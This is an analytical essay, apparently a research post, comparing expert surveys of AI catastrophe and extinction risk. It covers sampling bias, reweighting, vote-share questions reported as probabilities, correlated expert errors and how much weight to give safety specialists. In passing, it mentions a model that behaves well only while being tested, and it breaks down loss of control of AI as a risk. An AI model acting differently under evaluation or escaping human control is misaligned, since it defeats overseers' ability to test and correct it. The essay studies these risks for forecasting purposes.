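Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, aimed to survey the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutions, 1,773 people in all. Too few joined, so the team added names until it had 4,013, but it still defined its target population by the original lists. A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

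The team specified its population in advance, so readers can see and dispute its choices. For example, LEAP gives its four kinds of expert equal weight, so economists supply a quarter of the expert result on every question. That seems reasonable for a question about jobs but less so for one about losing control of AI. Most members of the public panel had already taken part in demanding research projects for the institute. Weighting can make them match other Americans in age, income and party, but it can't correct for their greater interest in forecasting.

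Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a looser process to recruit 272 specialists in AI risk. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The team invited 826 people whom it found through a database of authors and conference attendees or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it, so it's unclear what population these 109 represent.

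Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who nominate themselves may be more concerned about AI than other experts. They add that participants rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most.

### Who declined?

A good list of experts doesn't guarantee a representative panel. Of the 4,013 people on LEAP's expanded lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. Most of the panel's other experts probably joined because a colleague recommended them.

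Murphy and colleagues compared the people who took part with the population they had wanted. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of that population but 28% of respondents. The ratio of the odds is

(28 ÷ 72) ÷ (14 ÷ 86) ≈ 2.4

so people with these ties were about 2.4 times as likely to end up on the panel, although recommendations from colleagues may explain some of the difference. Staff of leading AI laboratories were less than half as likely as others to end up on it.

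This skew is larger than any that AI Impacts measured among AI authors, and the trait is much more closely related to people's opinions about AI risk than sex or region is. LEAP deliberately defined a tie broadly, to include anyone who worked on AI safety or existential risk and anyone whose employer had received money from funders linked to the movement. The definition therefore covered most of what people usually mean by the AI safety community.

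LEAP corrects for the skew by giving these respondents less weight. Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% on average and everyone else puts it at 5%. If every answer counts equally, the panel's average is 9.2% (0.28 × 20 + 0.72 × 5). If the group's share of the weight is reduced to 14%, the average is 7.1%.

Murphy and colleagues found that reweighting made no meaningful difference to their results. But their first three surveys asked about subjects such as electricity use, drug discovery and AI companions. A safety researcher whose views on electricity use are typical may still have unusual views on extinction, so the finding may not extend to AI risk. Reweighting also can't help if, among people with the same background, those who were more worried were more likely to join.

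People can also leave a panel. Although LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year, the number who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by another 4% in the third. But a panel lets researchers follow the individuals who stay. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave about nine months apart on a ten-point scale of how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New recruits can't have caused these increases, though people who dropped out may have changed their views differently.

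### What exactly is the catastrophe?

In Wave 9 of its LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about harms of very different sizes. One question was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

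This order is unusual. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower chances of extinction than experts did, but here they were slightly more worried than the experts. The public, which often sounds the most alarmed in opinion polls, was the least worried. Which group is most worried depends on the event.

Experts in Wave 9 also estimated the chance of a far larger catastrophe by 2100, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 10% if, by 2030, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks (rapid progress), and 2% if it is only a capable assistant (slow progress).

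The specialists in the Delphi study seem far more pessimistic, but the study defined catastrophe much more broadly. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. LEAP's question requires more than 800 million deaths. The specialists gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years if nobody takes extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

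LEAP's smaller harm event is a better match for the Delphi study's because both have a $100 billion threshold. Experts gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050. If it does happen by then, they thought there was about a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, not far below the Delphi study's 21.5% by 2030. The events still differ, since LEAP's requires only 50 deaths but doesn't count damage to democracy. Even so, much of the apparent gap between the two groups comes from defining "catastrophe" differently.

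Some surveys can't be matched with others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. An expert who would tolerate a 0.5% risk belongs to this majority whether they put the actual risk at 1% or 60%. The result is informative about what these experts would accept, but it can't be converted into a probability.

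### A vote share reported as a probability

Careful researchers can also misdescribe their own question. In LEAP's first survey, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. Experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about the share of panellists who would choose that description.

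Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect 10% to choose it anyway. The average share they should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

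The most likely share, however, is 10%. The same belief could therefore lead someone to answer 10%, 20% or 26%, depending on whether they gave the most likely share, their own probability or the average share. The institute's scoring rewards 26%, but few people would work that out during a survey. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

The institute asked about the panel's votes because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes, so it can reward accurate forecasts. It accepted the criticism of how it had reported the answers, and within a few weeks it changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but we still can't tell which question each respondent had in mind. The error affected one of 18 questions, and the critic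 who explained it most fully said it didn't invalidate the rest.

Readers also complained that the slow scenario was too ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress had to treat the slow scenario as the closest match. A member of the LEAP team replied that the words "best matching" covered slower futures too, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

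The dispute matters for AI risk because Wave 9's catastrophe estimates assume either rapid or slow progress, so an overall estimate also requires the chance of each scenario. The 2025 figures of 23% for rapid progress, 28% for slow and the remaining 49% for moderate are predicted votes, not probabilities. If they were treated as probabilities, and the risk under moderate progress were between 2% and 10%, the overall risk would be between about 4% and 8%, but this would not be LEAP's estimate.

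By spring 2026, LEAP was using a clearer form for a related question, asking experts for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. Researchers can still settle the question by counting votes, but experts now give the probability of a definite event.

### Why 100 experts may count as three

Experts who read the same papers and trust the same people make correlated judgements, so when they agree, each one shouldn't be counted as a separate piece of evidence. *Lessons Learned Citizen Forecasting Candidate Resignations and the 2024 US Presidential Election* explains that Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic argument for trusting large groups, originally required voters' judgements to be uncorrelated.

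Suppose n experts each estimate a risk. Their errors all have the same variance, s², and the errors of any two experts have an average correlation of r. If r is 0, one person's error says nothing about another's, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of the experts' average is then

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With independent experts, it would be s² ÷ n. The correlated experts are therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

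effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 100 experts have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3. Adding more experts barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is also about 3.3. At the same correlation, the summit's 59 respondents would count as 3.2 independent experts, and the 1,321 AI authors who answered the broad extinction question in 2023 as 3.3. The larger survey measures its population's views much more precisely, but it would provide hardly any more evidence about the risk itself.

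Asking people from a different community helps more than asking more people from the same one. If the correlation is 0.5 within a community and 0.1 between communities, 50 people from one community count as 1.96 independent experts. Adding 50 more from the same community raises this only to 1.98, but adding 50 from a second community raises it to about 3.3.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real correlation for AI risk. To measure it, researchers would need many similar questions with known answers to see whether people tend to be wrong in the same direction, but such a set of questions can't exist for human extinction.

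The spread of experts' answers doesn't reveal the correlation either. If a misleading argument raised everyone's estimate by ten points, the answers would be just as spread out. In LEAP's first three surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. Experts who disagree that much could still nearly all be too worried, or nearly all not worried enough.

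Forecasts of AI progress offer some evidence of shared errors. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on four tests. Researchers could use many such questions to calculate the correlation between forecasters' errors, but it might not apply to forecasts about extinction, where people have less data and may rely more on one another.

Averaging can still be useful when errors are correlated. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of the tournament participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts. The formula is a reason not to treat the number of experts as a measure of certainty.

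### Three figures side by side

The table sets out what each of the three surveys asked, and whom.

| | 2026 summit | 2023 AI authors | LEAP, Wave 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Invited leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety | Authors at six leading AI venues | Prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers |
| Outcome | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Deaths of more than 10% of people within five years |
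| Cause | Any | Future AI advances | AI |
| Deadline | 2100 | None in one version, 100 years in another | 2100 |
| Condition | None | None | Rapid or slow AI progress by 2030 |
| Date | February 2026 | Autumn 2023 | May–June 2026 |
| Median | 25% | 5% in both versions | 10% if rapid, 2% if slow |

The summit attendees and the AI authors are fairly easy to compare, because the two surveys asked about almost the same outcome and the deadline in the authors' 100-year version of the question is only about 23 years later than the summit's. The attendees' median estimate is five times the authors', but their mean is only 2.4 times as high (34% against 14.4%). The ratios differ because a minority of authors gave high answers, which raise the mean but not the median. Grace and colleagues found, for example, that one author in ten put at least a 25% chance on an extremely bad outcome from machines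 that outperform people at every task. Both statistics are valid, so a survey should publish enough of the distribution for readers to calculate both.

The summit's question also covered causes other than AI. In Wave 9, the median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid. Applying that share to the summit's 25% gives about 17% for AI. Attendees probably attribute a larger share to AI, so a reasonable guess is between 17% and 25%.

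Opinion may also have changed between the two surveys. The median among AI authors was 10% by December 2024, although small shifts in responses around a round number can move a median a long way. Depending on these adjustments, the remaining gap between the summit's median and the AI authors' median ranges from less than twofold to fivefold. No adjustment to the wording can remove the difference in population.

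LEAP's 10% is twice the authors' 5%, but it describes a less extreme outcome and assumes rapid progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a catastrophe of this size a 12% chance and extinction a 3% chance, a ratio of four to one. If the same ratio held for LEAP's experts, they would put extinction at about 2.5% with rapid progress and 0.5% with slow progress. The comparison is still inexact because the authors' figure also includes permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. But LEAP's experts could easily be less worried than the authors, even though their headline number is higher.

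The tournament matches LEAP much more closely than either of the other surveys does, because its catastrophe question used the same threshold and deadlines. The table gives the median estimated chance of the catastrophe by each date.

| By | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, if rapid | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | LEAP experts, if slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
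| 2050 | 5% | 5% | 0.73% | 1% |
| 2100 | 12% | 10% | 2.13% | 2% |

For 2050 and 2100, the tournament's AI experts gave nearly the same figures as LEAP's experts give when they assume rapid progress, while the superforecasters' figures were close to those LEAP's experts give for slow progress. So in 2022 the two groups may have agreed about how dangerous very capable AI would be and disagreed mainly about how soon it would arrive. The sceptics and concerned participants in the institute's later debate also disagreed a great deal about speed.

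The match could be a coincidence, since the tournament had only about 30 AI experts and took place almost four years earlier. Researchers could test the idea by comparing the estimates that experts and superforecasters give under the same scenario. If the estimates are close when both groups assume rapid progress, different expectations about the speed of progress explain much of the disagreement, but if the superforecasters' estimates are still far lower, much of it must have another cause.

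### Should safety specialists count for more?

Even if every group answered the same question, researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give each group. LEAP reduces the weight of people tied to effective altruism or AI safety to roughly their share of its original lists. This corrects for differences in who agreed to take part, but it assumes that the lists contained the right share of safety specialists.

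For LEAP's early questions about AI progress, the choice of weights made little difference. The institute compared its four kinds of expert in pairs and found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This result may not extend to questions about catastrophe, on which communities differ much more.

The best case for giving safety specialists extra weight is that they study the question full-time. A machine-learning researcher may be excellent at training models without ever having considered whether a model could behave well only while it is being tested. When a city wants to know whether a bridge will collapse, it asks structural engineers rather than averaging their opinions with those of economists and drivers. The fact that specialists were worried before they entered the field is a weak reason to discount their views.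 Many cancer doctors chose their speciality because they thought cancer was dangerous, and their opinions about cancer are still worth more than other people's.

The best argument against giving safety specialists' estimates of AI risk extra weight is that they lack the feedback engineers and doctors get. Engineers see whether their bridges stand, and doctors see whether their patients recover, so experience can correct a bad estimate. No safety specialist has seen an existential catastrophe, and years of study may improve someone's knowledge of the arguments without improving their estimate of the probability. Similarly, theologians know the arguments for God's existence better than most people do, but many of them believed in God before they studied theology, so a poll of theologians would be weak evidence that God exists.

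Saeri and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They chose specialists because distinguishing 24 kinds of risk takes detailed knowledge, but they acknowledge that generalist forecasters might give better-calibrated probabilities.

The objection about feedback also applies to the other groups. Grace and colleagues note that AI researchers are experts in AI research but have no known special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters have good records, but mostly on questions settled within a year or so.

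Track records therefore help with only part of the problem. The educated members of the public who answered the tournament's questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below its median participant, so some kind of skill or knowledge matters. But among the participants, accuracy did not help identify whose view of long-term risks to trust.

Early LEAP results include forecasts from spring 2026 of how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could already manage 3 hours and 6 minutes. All three groups had probably underestimated AI again.

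Instead of choosing one weight for each group, researchers can split the question into parts. A simple version for loss of control would be

chance of very capable AI by 2100 × chance that people then lose control of it × chance that this kills more than 10% of humanity

Suppose everyone assigns 80% to the first part, which is close to the LEAP median expert's estimate for artificial general intelligence, and 25% to the last. If a safety specialist gives 50% for losing control and a machine-learning researcher gives 5%, their overall estimates are 10% and 1%, a tenfold gap that comes entirely from that one part of the question.

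Safety specialists have the strongest claim to extra weight on that part, because they study it. Their claim is weaker on how fast AI will progress, where forecasters and machine-learning researchers know at least as much, and on how many people would die, where people who study wars and epidemics may know more. If surveys published each group's answers to each part, readers could apply their own weights and see how much the weighting changed the result.
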